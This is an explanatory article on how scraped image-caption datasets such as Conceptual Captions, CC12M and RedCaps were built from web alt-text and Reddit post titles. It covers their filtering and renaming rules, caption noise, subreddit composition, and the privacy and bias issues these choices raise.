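# Image-caption datasets scraped from Reddit and web alt-text: contents, caption noise, bias and consent

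## What scraped image-caption datasets are and what they are used for

An image-caption dataset is a large collection of pictures, each paired with text, that researchers use to train computer models to connect pictures with language. A scraped dataset contains pictures collected from the web with text that somebody had already attached to them for another reason, so nobody is paid to write descriptions. Google took the text of Conceptual 12M (CC12M, 2021) from the code of web pages. A group at the University of Michigan took the text of RedCaps (2021) from Reddit, a site where users post pictures and links in topic communities called subreddits.

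Each training example is an image-text pair, made up of an image and the text collected alongside it. The text is called a "caption" wherever it came from. *Conceptual 12M* (Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a photograph from its dataset with the caption "Hand holding a fresh mangosteen", and a picture of jellyfish captioned with a string of hashtags, star signs and wallpaper keywords. *RedCaps* (Desai, Kaul and colleagues, 2021) shows a Reddit photograph titled "itap of the taj mahal". Titles in the subreddit r/itookapicture habitually open with "itap". A post from r/shiba, a community for one breed of dog, is titled just "mlem!".

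### What alt-text is for

The mangosteen caption is alt-text, the text in a web page's HTML that stands in for an image when a reader cannot see it or a browser cannot load it. Screen readers read it aloud or convert it to Braille, browsers show it to people who turn images off to save data, and search engines use it to index images. W3C's *Images Tutorial*, a guide from the web's main standards body, recommends wording alt-text according to the image's purpose on the page. A printer icon that works as a button needs text about printing, and a purely decorative picture needs empty alt-text. A bird's appearance may need only a brief mention on a website about parks but a fuller description on one about birds.

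The HTML standard, WHATWG's *Living Standard* (2025), is stricter, requiring alt-text to replace the image rather than describe it. Its example is a story in which the reader stands in a field west of a house. "The house is white, with a boarded front door" is good alt-text because the paragraph still reads properly without the picture, while "A white house, with a boarded front door" is bad because it describes a picture and interrupts the story. The two are about equally useful for a model learning what houses look like. Other advice in the standard makes alt-text less useful for training such a model. Page authors should never put an image's caption in the alt-text, should not repeat what the neighbouring prose covers, and may find no value in describing a politician's face, since hair or skin colour doesn't matter to someone reading the news.

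Even careful alt-text can leave out most of what a picture shows, and the dataset does not include the surrounding page that would supply the missing information. Much alt-text is also careless. Desai and colleagues call it an often overlooked fallback that frequently holds file metadata or generic strings such as "alt img". They chose Reddit because people there use pictures and text together to communicate, which they expected to produce better captions. But people posting on Reddit also have a reason to leave things out of their titles, because their readers can already see the photograph.

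### Matching and generating

Models learn from these pairs in two main ways. In the first, the model learns which text belongs to which image. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, and the method is called contrastive training. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, a second network does the same for each text, and a similarity score compares the two lists. Training proceeds in batches. For a batch of *N* pairs, the model scores every image against every text, and the loss for image *i* is

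$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the similarity between image *i* and text *j*, and *τ*, the temperature, sets how heavily differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the text that really came with the image. CLIP adds the same loss in the other direction, from each text to all the images. With batches of 512 pairs, the size that Byrman, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?*, used, a model that finds every text equally likely has a loss of ln 512, or about 6.2. The loss approaches zero as the right text takes all the probability.

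A model trained this way can sort pictures into categories without labelled examples of those categories, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one sentence per category ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat") and picks the one with the highest score for matching the picture. The same scores let a user search a picture collection with a sentence.

In contrastive training, a caption only has to distinguish its picture from the others in the batch. The mangosteen caption does that easily, but captions that recur thousands of times do not. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that "Patent Drawing" appeared 10,027 times and "Throw Pillow" 3,246 times in a random sample of 20 million pairs from LAION-400M, a public collection of alt-text pairs. If two of those patent drawings are in the same batch, the loss treats the second drawing's caption as a wrong answer for the first,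 even though the captions are identical.

In the second kind of training, the model generates one half of the pair from the other. A captioning model receives the image and predicts the text piece by piece, and training raises the probability of each word the original author used. The model is therefore trained to predict every word, including words that could not be inferred from any picture. One CC12M caption reports that a US president was the first to attend a tournament at a particular sumo arena, and it ends with a photo agency's credit. A matching model can use "sumo" and ignore the rest, while a captioning model must also try to predict "first" and the agency's name. Desai and colleagues trained captioning models on RedCaps partly to reuse the image-processing component for other tasks, such as recognising kinds of food or breeds of pet.

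Text-to-image models instead generate a picture from a caption. Most current ones start with random noise and turn it into a picture in many small steps, guided by the caption. Inaccurate captions harm these models differently. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* that when a caption makes a claim the image does not support, it links a phrase to content that is not there, and the model learns from an inconsistent example.

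### Lists of addresses

Most of these datasets are distributed as a table with a web address and a caption in each row, sometimes with further details such as the subreddit a post came from. The table doesn't include the images, so the user runs a program that visits each address and saves whatever image it finds. SBU (an early dataset of Flickr photographs), CC3M (the predecessor of CC12M), RedCaps and the far larger pool behind DataComp (a benchmark for methods of choosing training data) were all released this way. Desai and colleagues justify this format by noting that when a Reddit user deletes a post, the image drops out of RedCaps too.

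Images at the listed addresses disappear from the web, so two papers may train models on different images even when they name the same dataset. *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (2026) obtained about half of CC3M. Saved copies also circulate. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) used images that someone had downloaded in 2021 and stored on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

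### The main datasets

The sizes below are counts at release.

| Dataset | Year | Where the pairs come from | Pairs | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBU | 2011 | Flickr photographs with their users' captions, found by keyword search | 1 million | Stony Brook University |
| Conceptual Captions (CC3M) | 2018 | Alt-text from web pages | 3.3 million | Google |
| Conceptual 12M (CC12M) | 2021 | Alt-text from web pages, with looser filters | 12.4 million | Google |
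| RedCaps | 2021 | Image posts and their titles from 350 subreddits | 12.0 million | University of Michigan |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | Alt-text from Common Crawl | 400 million | LAION |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | Alt-text from Common Crawl | 5.85 billion | LAION |
| CommonPool | 2023 | Alt-text from Common Crawl | 12.8 billion | DataComp research group |

Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation's free archive of web pages. LAION, a German non-profit, built its collections as a public counterpart to OpenAI's private training data for CLIP. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI assembled that data, about 400 million image-text pairs, by searching for texts that matched some 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query. Most attempts to reproduce or extend CLIP have relied on open collections, especially LAION's.

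CommonPool provides the unfiltered data for the DataComp benchmark. Each participant selects a subset of the pool, trains the same model on it with the same settings, and is scored on 38 tests, so any difference in the scores comes from the choice of data.

### Which of them researchers still use

Papers from 2025 and 2026 show that every dataset in the table except SBU is in use, though for different purposes. SBU matters here mainly because Desai and colleagues used it as a baseline for RedCaps.

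Google's CC3M and CC12M are standard datasets for experiments on contrastive training, because they are small enough for a university group to train on many times. Byrman and colleagues trained four types of model on CC3M to compare their geometry, and *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* and *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* both use the two datasets. The datasets are more useful for experiments than for building usable products. The models Byrman and colleagues trained averaged between 20 and 25 per cent accuracy over sixteen zero-shot classification tests. Researchers also use samples from LAION-400M in experiments. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) uses a million of its pairs to study how CLIP-like models arrange images and texts internally.

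CommonPool still serves its original purpose, and its participants now include an AI coding agent. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), the agent wrote filtering rules for the benchmark's smallest pool, saw the resulting score and revised the rules. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) tests its method on the same pool.

Oh and colleagues describe recaptioning, which means keeping scraped images but replacing their captions with model-written text, as standard for training text-to-image systems. Their release has new captions for about 490 million images, including roughly 325 million from DataComp and 11.5 million from CC12M. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) contains 103.8 million images with new captions written by several models. Of these images, 46.3 million come from the English part of LAION-5B and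 6.2 million from CC12M. One original caption in the collection reads "A typical plant body contains three basic organs: roots, stems, and leaves", evidently the heading of a textbook figure. The new captions describe the drawing, including its pink flower and brown soil.

Researchers have used RedCaps with both its original Reddit titles and replacement captions. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used RedCaps pictures as one of twelve image sets in text-to-image experiments, with one long model-written caption per picture. For *Impact of Language Guidance* (2025), researchers trained on the 2.8 million RedCaps pairs from 2020, once with the original titles and once with improved ones. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026) examines released versions of MERU, a family of image-text models trained on RedCaps pictures and titles.

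This split determines how widely a finding about one of these datasets applies. A flaw in the scraped captions applies directly to models trained on those captions. If a dataset has been recaptioned, only findings about the images still apply, and the new captions have faults of their own. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of this data was used to train the leading image generators because, as Zeng and colleagues note, even developers who publish their models' weights often keep the training data secret.

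### Three senses of "bias"

Writers on these datasets use "bias" for three things. The first is a difference between who appears in the pictures and a stated reference. For example, the share of pictures showing women, older people or people with dark skin may be compared with that group's share of a population. The people pictured were almost never asked to describe themselves, so these counts record how an annotator or a program judged them by their appearance.

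Bias can also appear in how captions describe people. If captions call a man "doctor" and a woman in the same pose "female doctor", the wording is biased regardless of how many men and women the dataset contains. Alt-text conventions make such bias harder to measure because an author who follows the HTML standard may leave out skin colour. A person's skin colour therefore cannot be inferred from a caption that omits it, and the captions that mention it are not a random sample.

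Bias can also lie in which texts are paired with which images across the dataset. A collection with equal numbers of men and women, and no gendered words in its captions, could still pair "engineer" mostly with pictures of men and "receptionist" mostly with pictures of women. Contrastive training would readily learn this association, since it learns only from the pairings.

Counting who is shown in a dataset requires looking at the images, and finding skewed pairings requires examining the images and captions together. Changpinyo and colleagues checked CC12M by examining which words occur near terms such as "man", "woman", "black" and "old", and they reported no large biases. Because they checked only the captions, they could detect skewed wording but not who appears in the images or which words accompany pictures of which people.

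## How alt-text became Conceptual Captions 3M and Conceptual 12M

Google built CC3M to train models that write captions. Such models imitate the text they learn from, so Sharma, Ding and colleagues (*Conceptual Captions*, 2018) wanted alt-text in fluent English that mentioned only things a model could learn to recognise in a picture. Their program went through about a billion English web pages containing more than 5 billion images and produced 3.3 million image-caption pairs, roughly one for every 1,500 images.

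Researchers soon began using CC3M for pre-training, the broad first stage of training before a model is adapted to a particular task. Changpinyo and colleagues thought CC3M's rules were too strict for pre-training, so they loosened many of them to make CC12M.

### From five billion images to 3.3 million pairs

The program filtered the images first, keeping only JPEG files larger than 400 pixels in both dimensions. It dropped any image whose longer side was more than twice the shorter one, and any that triggered a pornography or profanity detector. These filters discarded more than 65 per cent of the candidates. The size and shape rules remove icons, thumbnails and banners. The JPEG rule favours photographs, since websites often store logos and diagrams in other formats. *Hypernymization of named entity-rich captions for grounding-based multi-modal pretraining* (Nebbia and Kovashka, 2023)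 excluded GIF, PNG and SVG files from its own data for that reason.

The text filters were far stricter and let through only about 3 per cent of what reached them. Each alt-text had to contain a noun, a preposition and a determiner (a word such as "a", "the" or "some"). "Ferrari dice", an example from Sharma and colleagues, fails because it has no determiner or preposition. The program also rejected text that consisted mostly of nouns, repeated itself, began with a lowercase letter, had too many capitals, or was scored as strongly positive or negative by a sentiment classifier. It trimmed phrases like "click to enlarge picture" and "stock photo" from the ends of the text.

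Most of these rules target search keywords and hashtags, which website owners often put in alt-text. The rules make full sentences and descriptive phrases more common in the dataset, and headlines, product names and bare labels less common.

Another rule rejected any text containing a word that appeared fewer than five times in English Wikipedia. This catches file names and misspellings, but also unusual surnames. In the order Sharma and colleagues describe, the rule came before the step that replaces names, so the program rejected some captions because of a name it would have replaced anyway.

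The next check compared the text with the picture. An image classifier gave each image 5 to 20 labels from a set of around 100,000, and the program discarded the pair if no label matched any word of the alt-text, allowing for different word endings. About 60 per cent of the remaining candidates failed. For example, "The meaning of life" failed because no classifier label corresponded to it. The check favoured pictures of things that the classifier could recognise and that the alt-text's writer had named in ordinary words. One match was enough, so the check didn't test whether the rest of the caption was true.

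Machine-written alt-text probably passes this check easily, because it lists what another classifier detected in the same picture. Desai and colleagues found "image may contain" among the most common three-word phrases in CC3M and took it as a sign that software had written some of the alt-text.

Two more steps, which rewrote the captions and removed rare concepts, completed the pipeline.

| Stage of the CC3M pipeline | Share of incoming candidates lost |
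|---|---|
| Image filters | More than 65% |
| Text filters | About 97% |
| Overlap between text and image labels | About 60% |
| Rewriting of names, dates and places | About 20% |
| Removal of rare concepts | About 45% |

These shares are too rough to reproduce the final count. Applying the first three would leave 0.42 per cent of the images, or about 21 million, but Sharma and colleagues report that 0.2 per cent remained at that stage. The image filters may explain the gap, since "more than 65 per cent" is only a lower bound.

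### Replacing names with categories

Most captions that survived the filters still named people, places or organisations. To test the effect of keeping these names, Sharma and colleagues trained a captioning model on unaltered alt-text. For a photograph of the singer Jimmy Barnes at the Sydney Entertainment Centre, the model generated a caption saying that Justin Bieber was performing at the Billboard Music Awards. It had learned to include a singer's name and a venue in captions for concert photographs.

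Their remedy was hypernymization, which replaces specific names with general categories. Language software marked the names in each caption, and the program looked them up in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things. "Harrison Ford" and "Calista Flockhart" both have the category "actor" there, so the program replaced each name with "actor" and then merged "actor and actor" into "actors". It also deleted dates, locations introduced by a preposition, and proper nouns or numbers that modify another noun. A caption about the two actors at a film premiere in Deauville in September 2003 became "actors attend the premiere at festival".

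The program discarded about a fifth of the captions because they came out too short or garbled. It then counted the kinds of thing mentioned in the remaining captions and kept a caption only if every kind it had detected occurred more than 100 times, which left around 16,000 kinds. Google's accounts differ on some of the rarer ones. *Creating Conceptual Captions* lists "baguette" among the kinds dropped, while *Conceptual Captions*, the dataset's announcement (Sharma and Soricut, 2018), lists it among those kept.

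Rewriting the alt-text for CC3M removed much that a viewer could see or might want to know. "Two sculptures" became "sculptures", "Italian cuisine" became "cuisine", and "a Pakistani worker" became "a worker". Counts of nationality words in CC3M therefore reflect the rewriting as well as what people write on the web. The rewriting also removed first names, and with them a clue to gender that the original alt-text often contained.

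The method also depends on a name detector and a database, and either can fail. Nebbia and Kovashka, who built a similar pipeline for captions from Wikipedia and *The New York Times*, note that a name the detector misses stays in the caption, and that a partly recognised name may not match any entry. A name can also fit several categories. Their database, DBpedia, lists the cricketer Curtly Ambrose under "person", "athlete" and "cricketer", and they chose the most specific term. In CC3M, the sculptor Duncan McKellar became "person" even though the alt-text called him an artist. If the database is more likely to list occupations for famous people, captions about them will mention an occupation more often than captions about other people.

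Nobody can undo these changes using the released files. According to Google's *Conceptual Captions* GitHub page, the captions come only in rewritten, lower-case form, without the original alt-text.

### What CC12M relaxed and what it kept

Sharma and Soricut said in 2018 that looser settings could produce ten times as many pairs, with less accurate captions. CC12M has nearly four times as many pairs as CC3M. Changpinyo and colleagues thought that captions that are harder to learn from might even be an advantage in pre-training, so they left the alt-text as raw as they could.

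| Rule | CC3M | CC12M |
|---|---|---|
| File type and size | JPEG, over 400 pixels | Same |
| Longer side divided by shorter side | At most 2 | At most 2.5 |
| Pornography detector for images | Yes | Yes |
| Length of text | No limits published | 3 to 256 words |
| Noun and determiner | Required | Required |
| Preposition | Required | Not required |
| Capital letters and mix of word types | Checked | Not checked |
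| Repeated words | High rates rejected, limit unpublished | At most a fifth of the words |
| Count below which a word is rare | 5 | 20 |
| Text must match an image label | Yes | Yes |
| Names of people | Replaced with a category | Replaced with PERSON |
| Other names, dates and numbers | Replaced or removed | Kept |

All but one of the changes loosen or simplify the filters. The exception raises the rare-word threshold from 5 to 20, so a word must occur more often to count as acceptable. Changpinyo and colleagues say they raised it because the other changes let in more text. This suggests that they counted words in the alt-text rather than in Wikipedia, though they do not say.

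Without the rules on prepositions and capitals, CC12M includes product titles such as "The Good Times Floral Print Skater Dress", which has no preposition and a capital on every word. Its wider range of image shapes also lets in more panoramas and tall graphics.

The determiner rule still shapes the text, sometimes in odd ways. In the 100 rows displayed for a copy of CC12M on Hugging Face, nearly every caption contains a determiner. A single determiner is enough for a long list of keywords to pass. Changpinyo and colleagues mention that CC3M's rules would have excluded their jellyfish caption, with its hashtags and star signs, for having too many nouns and no preposition. It probably satisfied CC12M's determiner rule because one of its keywords is "The Adventure Zone". A caterer's listing with no other determiner seems to have qualified because of "All" in "All Event".

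Some boilerplate that CC3M's program trimmed also remains. Several of the 100 captions end in phrases such as "stock photography" or "royalty free illustration".

*Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (2021) loosened the rules further for another Google dataset. It followed the same collection method but replaced the heavy cleaning with a few filters based mainly on frequency. It excluded any alt-text shared by more than 10 images, any that contained a very rare word or word pair, and any shorter than 3 or longer than 20 words. The 10-image limit removed text such as "alt_img" and "1920x1080" without grammar rules, since both recur on many images. The resulting dataset had 1.8 billion pairs, about 145 times as many as CC12M.

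### One caption through both pipelines

Suppose a photo agency's website has a 1,500-by-1,000-pixel JPEG with this alt-text: "Chef Ana Ruiz holds a fresh mangosteen at the Riverside Market in Toronto on June 4, 2019 - Stock Photo".

In the CC3M pipeline, the image passes because its longer side is 1.5 times the shorter. The program trims "Stock Photo" from the text. The remaining text has nouns, determiners and prepositions. Seven of its seventeen words begin with a capital. Sharma and colleagues did not publish the limit, so that may or may not be too many. If the text passes and the classifier labels the image "fruit", "hand" and "market", then "market" matches a word in the caption.

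Rewriting then removes Toronto, the date and "Riverside". If the Knowledge Graph lists Ana Ruiz as a chef, the caption becomes something like "chef holds a fresh mangosteen at the market". The last step probably still discards the pair, because "mangosteen" would need more than 100 mentions and the word appears nowhere in the released CC3M. The pair would probably have survived if Ruiz had been holding an orange.

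CC12M would keep the pair with the caption "Chef PERSON holds a fresh mangosteen at the Riverside Market in Toronto on June 4, 2019 - Stock Photo". A model could now learn the name of the fruit, but the caption also includes the date again.

If the agency cropped the photograph to 2.3 times as wide as it is high, only CC12M would accept it. Only CC12M would accept a shop's picture captioned "The Riverside Mangosteen Tote Bag", as long as the classifier recognises a bag. Both pipelines would reject the caption "Fresh mangosteens" because it has no determiner, even though it is accurate.

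### The PERSON token

Changpinyo and colleagues left the alt-text raw, with one exception. To protect the privacy of people in the pictures, they replaced everything that Google's language software identified as a person's name with the word PERSON in angle brackets. They replaced celebrities' names too, and the change affected about 25 per cent of the captions. Of the 100 captions on Hugging Face, 24 contain the placeholder.

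That figure is the share of captions in which the software detected a name, which differs from the share that actually contained one. The software sometimes replaced ordinary words with PERSON. A caption about a cartoon has PERSON where the image's address has "bell", and another caption calls a pair of flip-flops "PERSON flops". In a third, donkey carts in Brazil transport "the PERSON", which the address shows to be sisal, a plant fibre. The software also missed names. A caption about a sculpture of the boxer Randolph Turpin still names him twice.

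Even when a caption correctly replaces a name with PERSON, the name can remain in the image's URL. The caption of a ballet print credits the painting to PERSON, but the URL ends in "edgar-degas". Stock agencies and newspapers often build file names from the original caption, so a photograph's URL may identify the person in it. Training a model on the captions alone would not expose it to these names, but anyone who downloads the table can read them.

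CC3M would turn a singer's name into "pop artist", adding an occupation that the alt-text's author may never have mentioned. CC12M replaces every name with the same token but keeps the surrounding words for a model to learn from, including any job title, nationality or gendered word. Changpinyo and colleagues accordingly found "person" far more often in CC12M than in CC3M, and "actor", "artist" and "player" less often.

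### Longer captions and rarer words

Captions average 20.2 words in CC12M and 10.3 in CC3M. Their lengths also vary much more in CC12M, with a standard deviation of 16.3 words compared with 4.5. Since no caption can have fewer than three words, this wide spread means that a minority of very long captions raises the average. Many of these come from Pinterest, where descriptions often turn into strings of search terms.

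Changpinyo and colleagues measured variety by the average number of times each different word occurs, which is 804.8 in CC3M and 370.0 in CC12M. This average normally rises as a collection grows, because common words keep recurring while new ones become scarce. CC12M's average is less than half of CC3M's even though it contains about seven times as much text. This average and the average caption length imply roughly 680,000 different words in CC12M, while Google counts 51,201 in the training part of CC3M.

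Some of these extra words don't name anything a model could learn to recognize in an image. For example, the captions include years again, and one of the captions on Hugging Face contains a stock agency's eight-digit serial number.

The counts for individual words show the effect of particular rules.

| Word | Occurrences in CC3M | Occurrences in CC12M |
|---|---|---|
| pokemon | 1 | 8,615 |
| chevrolet | 1 | 12,181 |
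| zanzibar | 0 | 1,138 |
| mehndi | 3 | 9,218 |
| keto | 6 | 6,046 |
| jellyfish | 456 | 2,901 |

Pokemon, Chevrolet and Zanzibar are names, which CC3M's program replaced or deleted. "France", "Africa" and "Toronto" are also absent from CC3M and frequent in CC12M. Mehndi, the art of decorating skin with henna, and keto, a diet, are not names, so hypernymization is less likely to explain their absence. CC3M's requirement of more than 100 mentions may have removed most of their captions, and its grammar rules would have removed many of the noun-heavy titles where such words tend to appear.

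"Jellyfish" increased about sixfold, slightly less than the amount of text did, so the greater number and length of the captions are enough to explain its rise. Changpinyo and colleagues also compared the datasets using 394 kinds of object from nocaps, a test of whether models can describe things missing from the usual captioning data. The typical object appears in 139 of every million CC3M captions and 250 of every million in CC12M. They take this as better coverage even after allowing for the size of the dataset. But CC12M's captions are twice as long, and the typical object is no more common relative to the number of words. The looser rules helped most with names and specialised words like "mehndi", and did little to make ordinary objects more frequent within the text. They also reduced the share of accurate captions, from 90.3 per cent in CC3M to an estimated 76.6 per cent in CC12M.

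The images in CC12M come from more than 100,000 web domains, over 40,000 of which supplied more than ten images each. Changpinyo and colleagues regard this as a sign of diversity, but the count does not show how much the largest domains contribute. Of 100 images listed on Hugging Face, ten are hosted by Pinterest and nine by Dreamstime, a stock-photo agency. With so few images, each company's true share could be half or nearly twice as large, but together they may well account for roughly a fifth of the dataset.

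### What Google has not disclosed

Google has not published a list of the pages it searched for either dataset. LAION and DataComp drew on Common Crawl's public archive, while *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) attributes CC12M to "Google's undisclosed crawlers". Changpinyo and colleagues give only the extraction date, May 2020. Without the list, an outsider cannot tell whether a group or country is rare in CC12M because few of the searched pages showed it or because the filters removed it.

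The records of the filtering are incomplete too. Sharma and colleagues published the losses at each stage for CC3M, but there are no such figures for CC12M, or even a count of the images it started from. Changpinyo and colleagues do not say whether they kept the sentiment filter. The limits on capitals and nouns in CC3M are unpublished, and the detectors and classifiers belong to Google.

The released table for CC12M also omits the address of the page where each image appeared. A researcher who wants to know who wrote a particular alt-text, or why, has to search for the page. The dataset's description on Hugging Face lists the people who produced the text as "Not specified".

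Outsiders can check the overlap between the datasets. Changpinyo and colleagues intended CC12M to have no images in common with CC3M, but about 63,000 image URLs appear in both. A researcher who trains a model on one dataset and tests it on the other needs to remove the shared images first.

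## How Reddit posts became RedCaps

To build RedCaps, Desai and colleagues first picked 350 subreddits whose members already posted photographs under descriptive titles, before downloading anything. They trusted these communities to supply usable captions, so they didn't check a title's grammar or compare it with the picture. Google, which searched the open web and discarded nearly everything it found, used programs to make both checks. The contents of RedCaps depend mostly on which subreddits were picked and how much their members posted.

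### Choosing the communities

Reddit's users set up and run subreddits, each with its own subject, rules and volunteer moderators, so a picture in r/sourdough very probably shows bread. Desai and colleagues chose subreddits by hand, looking for ones with many image posts. Most of the images had to be photographs rather than memes, drawings or screenshots, and most of the titles had to describe the picture rather than make a joke or a political point. The team skipped every subreddit that Reddit had banned or quarantined, or that was labeled NSFW ("not safe for work"), a warning of sexual or disturbing material.

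These criteria account for most of the missing subjects. They rule out memes, which are not photographs, and political communities, where titles tend to be commentary. The documentation also lists religion and science among the topics the team left out, without giving a separate reason for either. Some images related to both remain, because the team excluded communities rather than subjects. RedCaps has no subreddit for discussing religion, but it has 2,100 pairs from r/churchporn, which collects photographs of churches. (Many subreddits jokingly add "-porn" to their subject to mean beautiful pictures of it.) RedCaps has no general science subreddit either, but r/mycology, where people post pictures of fungi, supplied 83,600 pairs.

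Desai and colleagues also omitted subreddits whose main purpose is to share or discuss pictures of people, such as selfies and celebrity photographs, because they wanted as few people in the dataset as possible. Their chief concern was privacy, since the person in a photograph may not be the one who posted it and may never have expected to appear online. They were also concerned that pictures and titles from Reddit could carry stereotypes about gender or race.

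Google handled the same problem in CC12M by keeping images of people and replacing their names in the captions with PERSON. RedCaps has fewer images of people but does not hide their names, so if a post title names someone's grandmother, her name stays in the caption.

Leaving out selfie communities could not exclude every image of people. Members of r/pics can post photographs of almost anything, and r/streetphotography (10,100 pairs) and r/bicycling (80,800 pairs) are likely to show passers-by and riders. The team therefore also ran a face detector on the images, along with filters for nudity and slurs.

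### Collecting the posts

The collection program covered posts from 2008 to 2020, working through one subreddit and one year at a time. It got the posts' identifiers from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit, then requested each post's title, score and other details from Reddit's API, the interface programs use to read the site. It did not collect comments.

The program accepted images only from Reddit's own image server, Imgur and Flickr. Desai and colleagues say images on these hosts stay available unless the user deletes the post. The rule excluded pictures hosted on news sites, shops or personal blogs. If a post had several images, the program kept the first and paired it with the title. A post called "before and after" could therefore end up with only the "before" picture.

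A Reddit post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. The program dropped posts with a score below two, as well as any that the author or a moderator had marked NSFW. Reddit counts the author's own vote, so a post needs only one net upvote from other members to reach a score of two.

The team required posts to be at least six months old, so that the votes had time to settle. They first collected the data in early 2021, when posts from late 2020 were still too new. In August they collected everything again because users might have deleted posts in the meantime. By then, even the newest posts were about seven months old.

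Desai and colleagues call voting free quality control, since members vote down spam and dull pictures. But voting selects for entertaining titles as well as appealing pictures, and an entertaining title, such as a private joke, can be useless as a description. The title "mlem!" probably helped a post with a photograph of a dog. The low threshold limits this effect, because it removes only posts that almost nobody liked. The threshold is probably easier to reach in a large community, where more people see each post. Most records in the release include the score, so a researcher can set a higher threshold.

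About half of the pairs come from 2019 and 2020. Desai and colleagues expected the number of pairs to keep growing, promised yearly updates and predicted that RedCaps would be larger than CC12M by the end of 2021. The official RedCaps download tool still points to version 1.0, which stops at the end of 2020. The tool can also collect new posts, but only through Pushshift. Pushshift's *NCRI Reddit Access* now limits use to Reddit moderators, and only for moderation, so researchers can no longer repeat the 2021 collection the same way.

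### Cleaning a title

Four changes turn a Reddit title into a RedCaps caption. The table applies them to an invented title from a food subreddit.

| Step | Title after the step |
|---|---|
| Original title | Okonomiyaki お好み焼き at a café in Osaka 🍳 (cabbage pancake with squid) [OC] by @examplecook |
| Change capitals to lower case | okonomiyaki お好み焼き at a café in osaka 🍳 (cabbage pancake with squid) [oc] by @examplecook |
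| Remove accents, emojis and non-Latin characters | okonomiyaki at a cafe in osaka (cabbage pancake with squid) [oc] by @examplecook |
| Remove brackets and everything in them | okonomiyaki at a cafe in osaka by @examplecook |
| Replace social media handles | okonomiyaki at a cafe in osaka by USR |

The placeholder USR stands in square brackets in the real data.

Bracketed text on Reddit is often useless for training. Common examples are "OC" ("original content", a claim that the poster made the picture), image sizes, camera models and invitations to follow an Instagram account. In this title, though, the round brackets held the only words that describe what the dish looks like. With those words deleted, a model could still learn to connect the picture with "okonomiyaki", but not with "pancake", "cabbage" or "squid". The same rule would delete a bird's Latin name if the poster had put it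 in brackets after the common one.

Cleaning would leave nothing of a title written entirely in Japanese. About 12,000 captions, or 0.1 per cent, ended up empty. Desai and colleagues kept those pairs because the subreddit name still gives a model some information about the picture. The handle rule applies only to words that begin with "@", so if the poster had written "by my friend Kenji", the name would have stayed.

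Each RedCaps record contains the original title next to the cleaned one, so users can undo the cleaning, which users of CC3M cannot do. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for RedCaps* reproduces a 2019 record in which the poster reports finding something on a friend's property in the Florida Keys and adds, "She is now happily living in my house." Cleaning changed little in this title except the capitals. Neither version mentions that "she" is a plant, but the post comes from the subreddit r/airplants.

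Cleaning removed none of the 13.4 million posts the team had collected. The face, nudity and slur filters then removed about 1.4 million, leaving 12,011,111.

That is a loss of about a tenth. By comparison, *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) reports that filtering shrank LAION's data and YFCC-15M, a set of captioned Flickr photographs, by a factor of seven to eight. The comparison understates how much RedCaps left out, because the 13.4 million already excludes posts that failed the voting rule and posts from the thousands of subreddits the team never collected.

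### What the communities posted

Desai and colleagues published the number of pairs from each subreddit. The ten subreddits with the most pairs supplied 43 per cent of the dataset. The shares in the table are calculated from the published sizes, which are rounded.

| Subreddit | Pairs | Share of RedCaps | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/pics | 1.9 million | 16% | 16% |
| r/mildlyinteresting | 731,000 | 6.1% | 22% |
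| r/cats | 643,000 | 5.4% | 27% |
| r/food | 393,000 | 3.3% | 31% |
| r/itookapicture | 327,000 | 2.7% | 33% |
| r/sneakers | 314,000 | 2.6% | 36% |
| r/earthporn (landscapes) | 262,000 | 2.2% | 38% |
| r/gardening | 208,000 | 1.7% | 40% |
| r/foodporn | 202,000 | 1.7% | 41% |
| r/succulents | 201,000 | 1.7% | 43% |

The twenty largest subreddits supplied 54 per cent of the image-caption pairs in RedCaps. About half of the 350 subreddits supplied fewer than 10,000 pairs each, and together these subreddits account for about 7 per cent of the dataset. The smallest, r/jellyfish, supplied 713 pairs.

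Choosing subreddits gave the team only limited control over the contents, because a quarter of the dataset comes from r/pics, r/mildlyinteresting and r/itookapicture, where members can post nearly any subject. A photograph of a protest could get in through r/pics even though the team chose no political subreddits.

For most of the rest, the subreddit's name narrows the subject considerably. Thirty-eight subreddits, such as r/blackcats and r/greatpyrenees, are about cats or dogs, and they supplied about 1.8 million pairs, or 15 per cent. Food and drink subreddits supplied about 1.6 million, or 13 per cent. Much of the remainder comes from subreddits about plants, scenery, other pets and hobbies such as crochet, woodworking and mechanical keyboards.

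Within each subject, the number of image-caption pairs depends on what is popular on Reddit. RedCaps includes nearly 13,400 pairs from r/grilledcheese but 1,800 from r/chinesefood, and 99,100 from r/guns but 3,500 from r/jewelry. The dataset more accurately reflects what Reddit's users thought worth showing to strangers than the range of things people encounter in daily life, which is how Desai and colleagues see it. Those users are younger and more often male than American adults in general. People also tend to photograph the cake that came out well, and r/absoluteunits is for unusually large things. A model trained on these pictures learns from many finished dishes and prized sneakers but probably few ordinary shoes.

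The subreddit's name also works as a rough label. When Desai and colleagues trained captioning models, they split the name into words and put it before the caption, so a title from r/birdpics began with "bird pics". The trained models reproduced each community's way of writing captions. For the same photo of a cup of coffee, a model produced "itap of my coffee" when the prompt named r/itookapicture and "i made a heart latte" when it named r/somethingimade.

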